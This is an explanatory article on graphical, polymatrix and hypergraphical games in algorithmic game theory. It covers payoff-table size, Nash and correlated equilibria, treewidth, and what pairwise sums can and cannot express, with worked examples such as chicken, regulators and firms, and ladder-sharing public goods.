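# Graphical and Hypergraphical Games: Compact Descriptions of Games with Many Players

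## Games, payoff tables and what a compact description is

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties, called players, each make a choice and the result for each depends on the choices of all. The standard way to describe such a situation is a table that lists every player's payoff for every combination of choices. A table for two players fits on an index card, but one for twenty can run to millions of numbers, and nobody could write out one for a hundred. In many large games, however, most players have little effect on one another. A shopkeeper's profit may depend on the prices in two or three nearby shops and hardly at all on those in the rest of the country.

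Compact representations take advantage of this. A graphical game gives each player a small payoff table that covers only the player and its neighbours in a graph. In a hypergraphical game, each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from small games among groups of players. Game theory and its computational branch, algorithmic game theory, study how much such descriptions can express and which computations they make easier.

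### The payoff table

A finite game has players numbered 1 to $n$, each with a finite set of at least two actions (often called strategies). The players choose their actions at the same time. An action profile is a list with one action for each player. For every profile $s$, each player $p$ has a numerical payoff $u_p(s)$, which the player wants to maximize. The payoff table, or normal form, is the complete list of these payoffs.

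If each of the $n$ players has $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ profiles, and each profile needs $n$ numbers, so the table has $n \times m^n$ entries. With twenty players and two actions each, that is 20 × 1,048,576 = 20,971,520 entries. A twenty-first player raises this to 44,040,192, and a hundred players would need about $10^{32}$. The table grows much faster with the number of players than with the number of actions. For example, doubling the actions in a two-player game only quadruples its table.

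*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a small example of how local dependence shortens a game's description. A game with three players and three actions each has a full table of 81 entries. If each payoff depends only on the player's own action and the previous player's, three tables of nine entries suffice, or 27 numbers in all. With twenty players and two actions each, the same pattern needs 80 numbers instead of nearly 21 million.

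### Equilibria, with two drivers as the example

An equilibrium is a way of playing in which no player has a reason to deviate alone. There are several kinds, and a small game can show how they differ. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, use the game of chicken, in which two competitive drivers speed towards an intersection from different streets and each either stops or goes. The first number in each cell is the payoff of driver 1, who chooses the row.

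| | stop | go |
|---|---|---|
| **stop** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **go** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A pure Nash equilibrium is an action profile in which no player can gain by switching action while the others keep theirs. Chicken has two, the profiles in which one driver stops and the other goes. If both stop, either can raise their payoff from 4 to 5 by going, and if both go, either can raise it from 0 to 1 by stopping. Some games have no pure equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, at least one player can gain by switching in every profile.

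A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions. The players randomise independently, so the probability of a profile is the product of the individual probabilities. If player $q$ plays action $s_q$ with probability $x_q(s_q)$, then player $p$'s expected payoff is

$$u_p(x) = \sum_{s} x_1(s_1)\, x_2(s_2) \cdots x_n(s_n)\; u_p(s),$$

where the sum runs over all $m^n$ profiles. For two drivers that means four terms. For twenty players with two actions it means more than a million, each with a product of twenty probabilities in it, and an algorithm that searches for an equilibrium may need such sums again and again. Much of the practical value of local tables lies in shortening this one sum.

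A mixed Nash equilibrium is a list of mixed strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise its expected payoff by deviating alone. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one. In the third equilibrium of chicken, each driver stops with probability 1/2. Stopping then yields an expected payoff of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and going yields (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so neither driver can do better by changing that probability alone.

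Ortiz (2014), in *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games*, recalls that Nash presented a three-player game, inspired by poker, whose payoffs are all rational numbers but whose only equilibrium involves irrational probabilities. A computer cannot write such probabilities as fractions, which is a reason to use the epsilon-Nash equilibrium, a list of mixed strategies in which no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating alone. Suppose both drivers stop with probability 0.6. Stopping is then worth 2.8 and going 3.0, while the mixture earns 2.88. A driver who switched to going for certain would gain 0.12, so the pair of strategies is a 0.12-Nash equilibrium. Because $\epsilon$ depends on the units of payoff, Ortiz, like many authors, rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 wherever the lowest and highest are easy to find. On that scale the drivers' 0.12 becomes 0.024.

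A correlated equilibrium, an idea due to Robert Aumann, drops the requirement that players randomise independently. A trusted intermediary draws a whole action profile from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if following the advice is optimal for every player, given that the others follow theirs. Formally, for every player $p$ and every pair of actions $i$ and $j$,

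$$\sum_{s_{-p}} \left[u_p(i, s_{-p}) - u_p(j, s_{-p})\right] x(i, s_{-p}) \ge 0,$$

where $s_{-p}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $p$ and $x$ is the distribution over profiles. The Nash equilibria are exactly the correlated equilibria in which $x$ is a product of independent distributions.

A traffic light, the familiar case, picks "driver 1 stops, driver 2 goes" or the reverse with probability 1/2 each. Each driver then expects a payoff of 3, compared with 2.5 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The inequality for a driver who hears "stop" requires that the intermediary choose "both stop" no more often than "this driver stops and the other goes". This applies to both drivers, so "both stop" can have probability at most 1/3. Putting probability 1/3 on each of the three profiles without a crash gives each driver 10/3, more than the traffic light does. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden note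 that this distribution has the largest total payoff of any correlated equilibrium in this game.

### When the input itself is exponential

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities in the probabilities $x(s)$. Linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. The system has one unknown for each profile, so the method is polynomial in the length of the payoff table. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call problems of this kind easy "for the wrong reason", because the table's length is itself exponential in the number of players.

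Pure equilibria show the same effect more simply. A program can go through all $m^n$ profiles and test each player's $m - 1$ possible deviations. The number of comparisons is less than $m$ times the number of entries in the table, so exhaustive search counts as an efficient algorithm. The search is quick with twenty players and two actions each, but with a hundred players the table would be too large to write down, so being efficient relative to its size would have no practical use. Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2008), in *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set*, make the same complaint about coalitional games, in which groups of players earn a joint worth. They object that listing the worth of every possible group makes the input so long that the complexity questions become artificially trivial.

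The remedy is to measure running time against a shorter description. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden define a succinct game as a triple $(I, T, U)$. The set $I$ contains the valid descriptions, which a computer can recognise efficiently. Both $T$ and $U$ are polynomial-time algorithms. Given a description $z$ from $I$, the algorithm $T$ returns the number of players and how many actions each one has. Given $z$, a player and an action profile, the algorithm $U$ returns that player's payoff. The game is of polynomial type if the number of players and the number of actions per player both stay below a fixed power of the length of $z$. *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025) still uses this definition, with the same notation.

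Polynomial type excludes games that have a vast number of actions but a short description. For example, if drivers choose routes and $z$ contains only a road map, the number of routes can be exponential in the size of the map, so an algorithm could not list one driver's options in reasonable time. The game meets the definition if $z$ instead lists each permitted route.

Despite the name, the definition does not require $z$ to be short. A full payoff table qualifies as its own description. Running time is measured against the length of $z$, so a polynomial-time result is stronger when the description is more compact.

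### Three terms for hard problems

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, and here too researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Finding an equilibrium is already this hard in two-player games, whose payoff tables are small, so the hardness does not come from the length of the table.

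Complexity theorists use a separate class for the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium because an equilibrium always exists and only the search is difficult. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) presents Megiddo and Papadimitriou's argument that this search is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were, there would be a quick way to turn any logical formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game into either a solution of the formula or the answer "no solution". For a formula without a solution, an equilibrium would then be a short, checkable proof that none exists. Complexity theorists doubt that such proofs exist for every unsolvable formula.

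For each fixed $\epsilon > 0$, a polynomial-time approximation scheme finds an epsilon-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game, but the running time may grow very steeply as $\epsilon$ shrinks. If the running time is also polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, the scheme is called "fully" polynomial.

### Graphs, hypergraphs and treewidth

A graph is a set of points with lines, or edges, between some pairs of them. For example, if the points are four players A, B, C and D, lines might join A, B and C in a triangle and another might join C to D. In a directed graph the lines are arrows, which can show one-way dependence that plain lines cannot. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) uses the usual convention for games, an arrow from one player to another when the second player's payoff depends on the first player's action. If D's payoff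 depends on C's action but C's payoff does not depend on D's action, there is an arrow from C to D and none back.

A hypergraph has hyperedges, each of which may contain any number of points. In the picture, a single ring around A, B and C could replace the triangle. The ring would connect the same pairs of players as the three lines, but it would mark the three players as one group, whereas the lines could equally stand for three separate two-player relationships.

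Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, which is a connected graph without loops. It is defined by covering the graph with overlapping sets of points, called "bags", and arranging the bags in a tree. The two ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags that contain any given point must form one connected piece of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. For the triangle with its tail, the bags {A, B, C} and {C, D} give width 2, which is the smallest possible. Removing the edge between A and B leaves a tree, which needs only bags of two points, so the treewidth drops to 1. A graph that joins all $n$ points to one another has treewidth $n - 1$, the maximum for $n$ points.

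An algorithm can process the bags one at a time and pass partial results along the tree. Ortiz explains that the running time of such methods is linear in the number of bags and exponential only in the size of the largest bag. A hundred players in a long chain can therefore be easier to handle than fifteen who all affect one another.

### Coverage, size and visible structure

Authors often rank representations by "expressive power", which can mean at least three things. In this report, coverage is the set of games a representation can describe, size is the number of payoff entries it needs for a given game, and visible structure is what a reader can learn about who affects whom, and in what groups, without looking at the numbers.

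Two of the representations that Greco and colleagues study for coalitional games show that covering more games can require a longer description. The first is a graph with a weight on each edge, where the worth of a group is the sum of the weights inside it. In one example, five weights fix the worths of all sixteen groups of four players. But no choice of weights can express simple majority rule, under which a group is worth 1 exactly when it contains more than half the players. The second is a list of rules that each add a value when certain players are present or absent. It can express every coalitional game, but for some games the list grows exponentially long. The full payoff table also covers every game and has the largest size.

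The benefit of making structure visible is easier to overlook. Suppose that in the twenty-player game with two actions, player 1's payoff does not depend on player 20's action. Confirming this from the payoff table requires comparing 524,288 pairs of entries, whereas in a graph the missing line between the two players shows it at once.

Losing such information can matter even when the payoffs stay the same. Ortiz discusses a conversion between two kinds of game with local tables that is efficient in theory and preserves every payoff, but still describes the loss of expressive power in practice as clear and significant. The conversion does not reduce coverage and increases size only moderately, but it fills gaps with tables of zeros, so the list of groups no longer shows whose payoff each group affects.

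If no line joins two players, there is no direct influence between them. A line allows for direct influence but does not guarantee it, because the entries in a player's local table may not vary with that neighbour's action.

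## Graphical games: payoffs that depend on neighbours

*Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001) introduced graphical games for situations in which each player needs to consider only a few others. For instance, a salesperson competes mainly with the salespeople in adjoining regions, and an employee deals with a supervisor and perhaps some direct reports. A computer in a network shares its load with the machines it is connected to. In these cases, a map, an organisation chart or a wiring diagram already provides the graph.

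### The definition

A graphical game consists of an undirected graph with one point for each player, and one local table for each player. The neighbourhood $N(p)$ contains player $p$ and everyone who shares an edge with $p$. The local table $M_p$ lists a payoff for every combination of actions of the players in $N(p)$, and the payoff in the whole game is

$$u_p(s) = M_p(s_{N(p)}),$$

where $s_{N(p)}$ is the part of the action profile $s$ that concerns the neighbourhood. The rest of the theory, including Nash's theorem, stays as it was.

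If everyone has $m$ actions and the largest neighbourhood has $k$ members, each local table has at most $m^k$ entries, so the game needs at most $n \times m^k$ entries in total. With 20 players, two actions and $k = 4$, the game needs at most 20 × 16 = 320 entries, compared with 20,971,520 in the full payoff table. A twenty-first player adds only 16 more if $k$ stays at 4. Calculating a player's expected payoff also takes a sum of at most 16 terms instead of over a million.

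*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2011) gives an example with landowners on both sides of a road. Each builds a factory, houses or a shopping mall, and their payoff depends only on their own choice and those of their neighbours to the north, to the south and across the road. A landowner with all three neighbours needs a table of $3^4 = 81$ entries. The four landowners at the ends of the road have one neighbour fewer and need 27 entries each. Twenty landowners therefore need 16 × 81 + 4 × 27 = 1,404 entries, compared with nearly 70 billion in the full payoff table.

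### Every game fits, but not every game shrinks

Graphical games can represent any finite game. If every pair of players is joined by an edge, each neighbourhood contains all the players, and the local tables are the original payoff tables. Ortiz therefore treats the normal form as a special case, the graphical game on the complete graph. This generality does not guarantee a small description, because the description's size depends on the size of the neighbourhoods. The totals below are for twenty players with two actions each, all with neighbourhoods of the same size.

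| Players in each neighbourhood ($k$) | Payoff entries |
|---|---|
| 4 | 320 |
| 8 | 5,120 |
| 12 | 81,920 |
| 16 | 1,310,720 |
| 20 | 20,971,520 |

The description stays small only if every player has few neighbours. If one player's payoff depends on all the others, that player's table alone has 1,048,576 entries, however few neighbours everyone else has.

An edge also shows only that one player's action affects another's payoff, not by how much. Two players need an edge whether the action changes the payoff by a thousandth of a point or by a thousand points. In the survey chapter *Graphical Games*, Kearns (2007) therefore recommends the representation for games with a small number of strong influences on each player. It suits traffic poorly because every car on a road slows every other car a little. Game theorists have other models for such cases, such as congestion games.

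Even when every local table is small, a player can influence others outside its neighbourhood. In one example, twenty players stand in a line. The first earns 1 for playing action A and nothing for action B, and each of the others earns 1 for copying the player just ahead. In equilibrium all twenty play A. If we swap the first player's two payoffs, all twenty play B, including the last, whose local table has not changed and does not include the first player's action. As Kearns points out, players with no edge between them can affect each other through a common neighbour, so an equilibrium still needs coordination across the whole population.

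### One-way influence

Babichenko and Tamuz (2014), in *Graphical potential games*, give an exact condition for leaving out an edge. If $p$ and $q$ are not neighbours, replacing $q$'s action with a fixed default action must leave $p$'s payoff $u_p$ unchanged in every profile. Any default will do, since all of $q$'s actions must give $p$ the same payoff when the other players' actions are fixed. In an undirected graph, the condition must also hold with $p$ and $q$ swapped. If only one player affects the other, the edge is still required, and each player's payoff table must include the other's action.

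In a two-player example, a regulator inspects strictly or lightly, and a firm complies with the rules or cuts corners. The regulator has a mandate to be strict, so it earns 1 for strict inspection and 0 for light inspection, whatever the firm does. The firm earns 2 for complying. If it cuts corners, it earns 0 under strict inspection and 3 under light inspection. The firm's table needs an entry for each of the four combinations. Two numbers would be enough for the regulator, but the undirected edge makes the firm its neighbour, so its table also has four entries, with each number written twice.

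Two surplus entries hardly matter, but the surplus is far larger when the same regulator supervises nineteen firms whose payoffs don't depend on one another's actions. In the undirected graph, the regulator is a neighbour of every firm, so its table has 1,048,576 entries, half of them ones and half zeros. The firms add four entries each, for a total of 1,048,652. A directed graph, with an arrow from the regulator to each firm, needs only 78 entries, 76 for the firms and two for the regulator.

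In the directed version, a player's neighbourhood consists of the player and everyone with an arrow pointing to that player. Jiang and Safari (2010), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, give the size of the description as $n \times m^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the largest number of arrows pointing to any one player. (The added 1 counts the player, whom $k$ already includes.) Outgoing arrows do not enlarge the sender's table. Jiang and Safari also observe that directed graphs are more general, because an undirected edge is equivalent to a pair of arrows. In the earlier three-player game, each payoff depended only on the player's own action and the previous player's, so a directed graph with arrows in a circle needs only 27 numbers. Without directions, all three players are neighbours of one another, and the description needs the full 81.

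Most of the literature uses undirected graphs. Kakade, Kearns and colleagues (2003), in *Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games*, say they do so for simplicity, and grant that a directed graph can be sparser and save more space. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria: Hard and Easy Games*, also use undirected graphs, but mention the directed "influence graph" as a natural alternative.

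Arrows also show structure that an undirected graph leaves out. When they form no cycle, as with the regulator and the firms, a pure equilibrium always exists, and Jiang and Safari note that it is easy to compute. The players' choices can be settled in the order of the arrows, so the regulator chooses strictness and then every firm complies. If the regulator instead gains 1 from strictness when the firm cuts corners, loses 1 from it when the firm complies, and gets 0 for leniency, the arrows run both ways and there is no pure equilibrium. The firm complies under strict inspection, the regulator then becomes lenient, the firm cuts corners, and the regulator becomes strict again. Both games have the same undirected graph, a single edge between two players, but different directed graphs.

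Two differences in convention can mislead a reader who moves between papers. Blum and colleagues and Jiang and Safari draw arrows in the usual direction, but Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2020), in *Graphical Games and Decomposition*, draw them from the player whose payoff changes to the one who causes the change. Papers also differ on what counts as being affected. Suppose the regulator with the mandate also receives a bonus whenever the firm complies, regardless of how strict the inspection was. The bonus changes the regulator's payoff but not the gain from being strict. Under the original definition, the regulator's table must now include the firm. Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2020), in *Separable Games*, allow each payoff an extra term that does not depend on the player's own action, so under their definition the regulator still need not list the firm. Their version suits questions about equilibria,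 which depend only on gains from switching, while the original is safer for questions about how well off the players are.

### The analogy with probabilistic models, and where it stops

Kearns and colleagues compare graphical games with Bayesian networks, which describe probability distributions over many variables. A Bayesian network has a directed graph and, for each variable, a local table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. With enough edges, graphical games can represent any game and Bayesian networks can represent any distribution. Both save an exponential amount of space when the neighbourhoods are small, but a small number of neighbours does not seem to be enough to make the main computation easy in either model. The comparison has also led to algorithms such as TreeNash, which looks for equilibria by passing messages along a tree.

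But the numbers in the tables mean different things. Kearns describes interactions as stochastic in the statistical models and strategic in graphical games. A Bayesian network's tables determine one probability distribution, while a graphical game's tables specify payoffs, and the same payoffs can have several equilibria, each with its own distribution over actions.

The edges also differ in meaning. In a Markov network, the undirected relative of a Bayesian network, two variables without an edge are independent given the values of the variables that separate them. In a graphical game, an edge means that one player's payoff may depend on the other's action. Players who share an edge can still act independently, and players who don't can have correlated actions, as the drivers in the game of chicken show.

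Each driver's payoff depends on what the other does, so the graph has an edge between them. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, their actions are uncorrelated. Adding a traffic light leaves the game and its graph unchanged, but the actions become perfectly correlated, since exactly one driver stops.

Correlation can also appear between players who share no edge. If a second pair of drivers meets at a crossing on the far side of town, the graph has two separate edges and no path between the pairs. Suppose one coin toss sets the lights at both crossings, so that either the northbound drivers go and the eastbound drivers stop, or the reverse. Each outcome is a pure equilibrium, and Kakade and colleagues note that any random mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium. The coin toss therefore produces a correlated equilibrium in which the two northbound drivers always do the same thing,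 although they have no influence on each other. A separate coin for each crossing would give all four drivers the same expected payoffs. Kakade and colleagues prove that any correlated equilibrium can be replaced by one with the same expected payoffs whose correlations follow the neighbourhoods of the game.

*Game theory of undirected graphical models* (2024) instead uses a graph over the players to record dependence between their actions. If the only edges join Alice to Bob and Alice to Carol, Bob's action is independent of Carol's given Alice's. Because players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, Nash equilibria belong to the graph with no edges, even if every player's payoff depends on everyone's actions.

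For some purposes, games can be translated exactly into statistical models, but the translation changes the graph. Daskalakis (2018), in *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields*, turns the search for a pure equilibrium into a problem about a Markov network that joins every two players who appear together in some player's neighbourhood. If A, B and C stand in a line, whether B's choice is a best response depends on A and C jointly, so the network joins A and C with an edge that is missing from the game's graph. For the undirected form of the game with a regulator and nineteen firms, the network joins all twenty players to one another.

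### The same graph for different games

A graph shows which actions affect a payoff but not how they affect it, so it leaves out regularities such as players having identical local tables. If twenty players with neighbourhoods of four all have the same table, a graphical game still stores 320 entries for only 16 different numbers. Jiang and Safari propose an extension in which each neighbourhood has a colour and an order, and neighbourhoods of the same colour share one table.

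A more important omission concerns the neighbours' effects on a player, which may be separate from one another or joint. Arditti and colleagues illustrate this in *Separable Games* with two familiar games that can be played on any graph. In a network coordination game, a player gains from choosing the same action as each neighbour, say 1 point per match. In a best-shot public good game, action 1 means buying something that neighbours can borrow, such as a ladder. Having the use of a ladder is worth 1 and buying one costs $c$, here 0.4. The payoffs of a player with two neighbours are these:

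| Neighbours who play 1 | Coordination: player plays 0 | Coordination: player plays 1 | Public good: player plays 0 | Public good: player plays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| both | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

The two games differ in what a player gains by switching from 0 to 1. In the coordination game the gain is −2, 0 or 2. Each neighbour who plays 1 adds 2 to it, whatever the other neighbour does, so the payoff is a sum of two-player games, one with each neighbour. In the public good game the gain is 0.6 if neither neighbour has a ladder and −0.4 if one does. It is still −0.4 if both do, because one ladder to borrow is as good as two. If the neighbours' effects were separate, the second ladder would lower the gain by another point, to −1.4, so no sum of two-player games can reproduce this payoff.

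Both games have the same graph and the same number of entries. They can also be combined in one game. In *Graphical Games and Decomposition*, Arditti and colleagues describe an eight-player game in which seven players want to match their neighbours and the eighth would rather borrow than buy. The graph does not show which player differs from the rest, so one has to check the local tables to find out.

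For a player with two neighbours, splitting the payoffs into two-player games saves no space, since two tables of four entries are as large as one table of eight. With nine neighbours, a graphical game needs a local table of 1,024 entries for both the coordination game and the public good game. Nine tables of four entries, 36 numbers in all, describe the coordination payoffs completely. The public good game cannot be written as a sum of two-player games, although it can be stated in one line.

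## Polymatrix and hypergraphical games: payoffs added up from small games

In a network coordination game, a player collects points from each neighbour separately, so a few small two-player tables can replace one large local table. In a polymatrix game, every player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games. Janovskaja (also spelled Yanovskaya) studied these games in *Equilibrium points in polymatrix games* (1968), more than thirty years before graphical games appeared. Hypergraphical games extend the idea from pairs to groups of any size.

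### Polymatrix games

In a polymatrix game, every pair of players $p$ and $q$ plays a two-player game. Each player chooses one action, uses it in all of its games and receives the total:

$$u_p(s) = \sum_{q \neq p} u_{pq}(s_p, s_q).$$

Here $u_{pq}$ is the table of $p$'s payoffs in the game against $q$. Each player must choose the same action in all of its games, so the small games cannot be solved one at a time. For example, a player who earns 3 for matching one neighbour and 2 for matching another must give up one of the rewards whenever the two neighbours choose different actions.

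A polymatrix game with $n$ players and $m$ actions each has $n(n-1)$ tables of $m^2$ entries. For twenty players with two actions each, that is 380 × 4 = 1,520 entries, compared with 20,971,520 in the full payoff table. A twenty-first player adds only 160 entries to the polymatrix tables.

If many pairs of players don't affect each other, a graph can show which pairwise games to list. The sum then runs only over $p$'s neighbours, and Ortiz calls the result a graphical polymatrix game. If everyone has two actions, a player with 20 neighbours needs 20 × 4 = 80 entries, while a joint table for the same 21 players needs $2^{21}$ = 2,097,152. Each additional neighbour adds four entries to the pairwise tables but doubles the size of the joint table.

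Expected payoffs become equally short. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so, as *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* spells out,

$$u_p(x) = \sum_{q \neq p}\, \sum_{a} \sum_{b} u_{pq}(a, b)\, x_p(a)\, x_q(b),$$

where $a$ runs over $p$'s actions and $b$ over $q$'s.

For the player with 20 neighbours, this takes 80 terms with two probabilities in each, while the joint table would take two million terms with 21 probabilities in each.

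The formula also makes the expected payoff of each of player $p$'s actions linear in the other players' mixed strategies, because it contains no products of different players' probabilities. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) expresses this with a single matrix. If we write all the players' mixed strategies as one list, multiplying the list by a fixed matrix gives the expected payoff of every action of every player. With twenty players and two actions each, the list has 40 probabilities and the matrix has 1,600 entries. Eighty of these are zeros, because nobody plays against themselves, and the other 1,520 are the payoff entries of the game.

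This linearity made an early algorithm possible. In a Nash equilibrium, each action either has probability zero or earns as much as the player's best action. With linear payoffs, these conditions form a linear complementarity problem, a system of linear conditions in which at least one of each pair of quantities must be zero. Howson (1972), in *Equilibria of Polymatrix Games*, generalised a path-following method for such problems, which gave a constructive proof that every polymatrix game has an equilibrium. The path may be long, since finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for two-player games, the smallest polymatrix games. In the zero-sum case, however, Cai, Candogan and colleagues find equilibria by linear programming in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*.

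Linearity also limits which games can be polymatrix games. Once we know which actions the players use with positive probability in some equilibrium, the remaining conditions are linear equations and inequalities. If the payoffs are rational numbers, such a system has a rational solution whenever it has any solution, so a polymatrix game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium in rational probabilities. Nash's three-player game inspired by poker cannot be a polymatrix game, because its payoffs are rational but its only equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

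### What pairwise sums leave out

In a smaller example of the problem, three players each choose 0 or 1, and player 1 earns one unit when the sum of the three actions is even. To test whether this payoff could be a sum of pairwise terms, we can give each profile a plus sign if its actions sum to an even number and a minus sign if they sum to an odd number.

| Actions of players 1, 2, 3 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
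|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of player 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | − |

Adding the payoffs with these signs gives 4. A term that depends only on the actions of players 1 and 2 has the same value whether player 3 chooses 0 or 1, but those two profiles have opposite signs, so the term cancels out. Terms for players 1 and 3 cancel in the same way. Every sum of pairwise terms therefore totals 0, so no choice of tables can produce the parity payoff. Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2024), in *On the Separability of Functions and Games*, turn this kind of cancellation into a general test for how far a function splits into a sum of terms with fewer variables.

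A payoff can have a signed total of 0 and still not fit a polymatrix game. Suppose player 1 receives a bonus of one unit whenever players 2 and 3 choose the same action, whatever player 1 does. The signed total is 0, but the bonus depends on players 2 and 3 jointly, so payoffs from player 1's separate games against each of them cannot add up to it. The bonus does not affect the equilibria, because it never gives player 1 a reason to switch actions.

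Parity is a more serious case. If players 2 and 3 match, player 1 prefers action 0, and if they differ, player 1 prefers action 1. In a polymatrix game with two actions, the gain from switching from 0 to 1 is a base amount $b$ plus a fixed amount for each other player who chooses 1, say $v$ for player 2 and $w$ for player 3. Player 1's preferences require

$$b < 0, \qquad b + v + w < 0, \qquad b + v > 0, \qquad b + w > 0.$$

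The first two conditions add up to $2b + v + w < 0$ and the last two to $2b + v + w > 0$, which is a contradiction. So no polymatrix game can reproduce player 1's preferred actions, let alone player 1's payoffs.

The public good game with the ladders is closer to a polymatrix game. A player with two neighbours gains 0.6 from buying if neither neighbour buys, and −0.4 if one or both do. In a polymatrix game, the gains can be 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4 when zero, one and two neighbours buy, so they have the same signs as in the original game. If three players are all neighbours of one another, both games have the same pure equilibria, the three profiles in which exactly one player buys.

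The polymatrix version and the original have different mixed equilibria. Suppose all three players buy with the same probability $x$. In the polymatrix version, a player is indifferent when $0.6 - 2x = 0$, so $x$ is 0.3. In the original, a player is indifferent when the chance that neither neighbour has a ladder is 0.4. This means $(1-x)^2 = 0.4$, so $x = 1 - \sqrt{0.4}$, which is irrational and about 0.37. Whether the polymatrix version is good enough depends on which equilibria one wants to study.

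Changing the rule for combining the small games can also make the public good game fit. *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* considers games in which a player receives the largest of its pairwise payoffs instead of their total. If each pair's table gives a player 0.6 for buying a ladder, 1 for going without when the neighbour has one, and 0 when neither does, the largest payoff is exactly the player's payoff in the public good game. This takes four entries per neighbour, but the expected payoff no longer splits into a sum.

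Pairwise sums can represent only a small part of the space of possible payoffs. With ten players and two actions each, player 1's payoff is a list of $2^{10}$ = 1,024 numbers that can vary independently, so the possible payoffs form a space of 1,024 dimensions. Nine pairwise tables contain only 36 entries, and their sums span fewer than 36 dimensions because some entries are redundant. For example, adding 5 to every entry of one table and subtracting 5 from every entry of another leaves the total unchanged.

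To count only the independent numbers, fix player 1's action. The payoff is then a base amount plus an adjustment for each of the nine other players who chooses 1, which makes ten numbers. Player 1 has two actions, so pairwise payoffs span 20 dimensions of the 1,024. In general they span

$$m\,[\,1 + (n-1)(m-1)\,]$$

of the $m^n$ dimensions. For twenty players with two actions, that is 40 of 1,048,576, and a payoff table filled with random numbers will practically never be a polymatrix game.

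However, the games that people want to study are not random, and pairwise terms are enough for some families. In a potential game, a single function of the action profile, the same for all players, changes by exactly a player's gain whenever that player switches action. In *Graphical potential games*, a different paper from Babichenko and Tamuz's of the same title, Ortiz shows that if the graph of such a game has no triangles, as in a tree or a grid, each player's gains from switching are sums of pairwise terms. So if player 1 is between players 2 and 3 in a line and has a parity payoff, the game cannot be a potential game, whatever payoffs the other two players have.

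Polymatrix games are also convenient for testing algorithms. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) uses them for its experiments with many players because one can choose a graph of low treewidth first and then fill in the two-player games.

### Hypergraphical games

The parity payoff needs a table for three players at once. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden define a hypergraphical game by a hypergraph over the players and, for each hyperedge $h$, a complete game among the members of $h$. Each player again uses one action in all its games and adds up the payoffs:

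$$u_p(s) = \sum_{h \,\ni\, p} u_{p}^{h}(s_h),$$

where the sum runs over the hyperedges that contain $p$, and $s_h$ lists the actions of their members. A hyperedge with $|h|$ members has a table of $m^{|h|}$ entries for each of them, so the whole description has $\sum_h |h|\, m^{|h|}$ entries. Every member has a table in the game of every hyperedge it belongs to, even if the table contains only zeros, whereas multi-hypermatrix games allow a table to count for one member only.

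If every hyperedge has two members, the game is a polymatrix game. Hypergraphical games can describe every finite game, because a single hyperedge containing all the players can hold the full payoff table. The size of the description depends on whether a particular game needs many large hyperedges or only a few.

A two-level coordination game from Arditti and colleagues shows the advantage of having only a few games with more than two players. Players decide whether to adopt a new technology. Each player benefits more when more of the population makes the same choice, and gets an extra benefit if all of their close collaborators do. Suppose twenty players work in five teams of four. Each earns a point for every other player who makes the same choice, plus a bonus if their team is unanimous.

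A polymatrix game cannot represent the bonus, because the value of one teammate's agreement depends on whether the other two agree as well. A graphical game can represent it, but every player's payoff depends on everyone's actions, so the description has the full 20,971,520 entries. A hypergraphical game needs 1,520 entries for the pairs and 5 × 4 × 16 = 320 for the teams, for a total of 1,840. Adding the payoffs from the 30 pairs within teams to the team tables removes the need for separate tables for those pairs and reduces the total to 1,600.

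Larger hyperedges are less attractive when one has to list all of them. The next table is again for ten players with two actions each. For each hyperedge size, it gives the number of hyperedges that contain player 1, the number of entries in player 1's tables, and the dimension of the space of payoffs those tables can produce.

| Players per hyperedge | Hyperedges with player 1 | Entries for player 1 | Dimensions, out of 1,024 |
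|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 20 |
| 3 | 36 | 288 | 92 |
| 4 | 84 | 1,344 | 260 |
| 5 | 126 | 4,032 | 512 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

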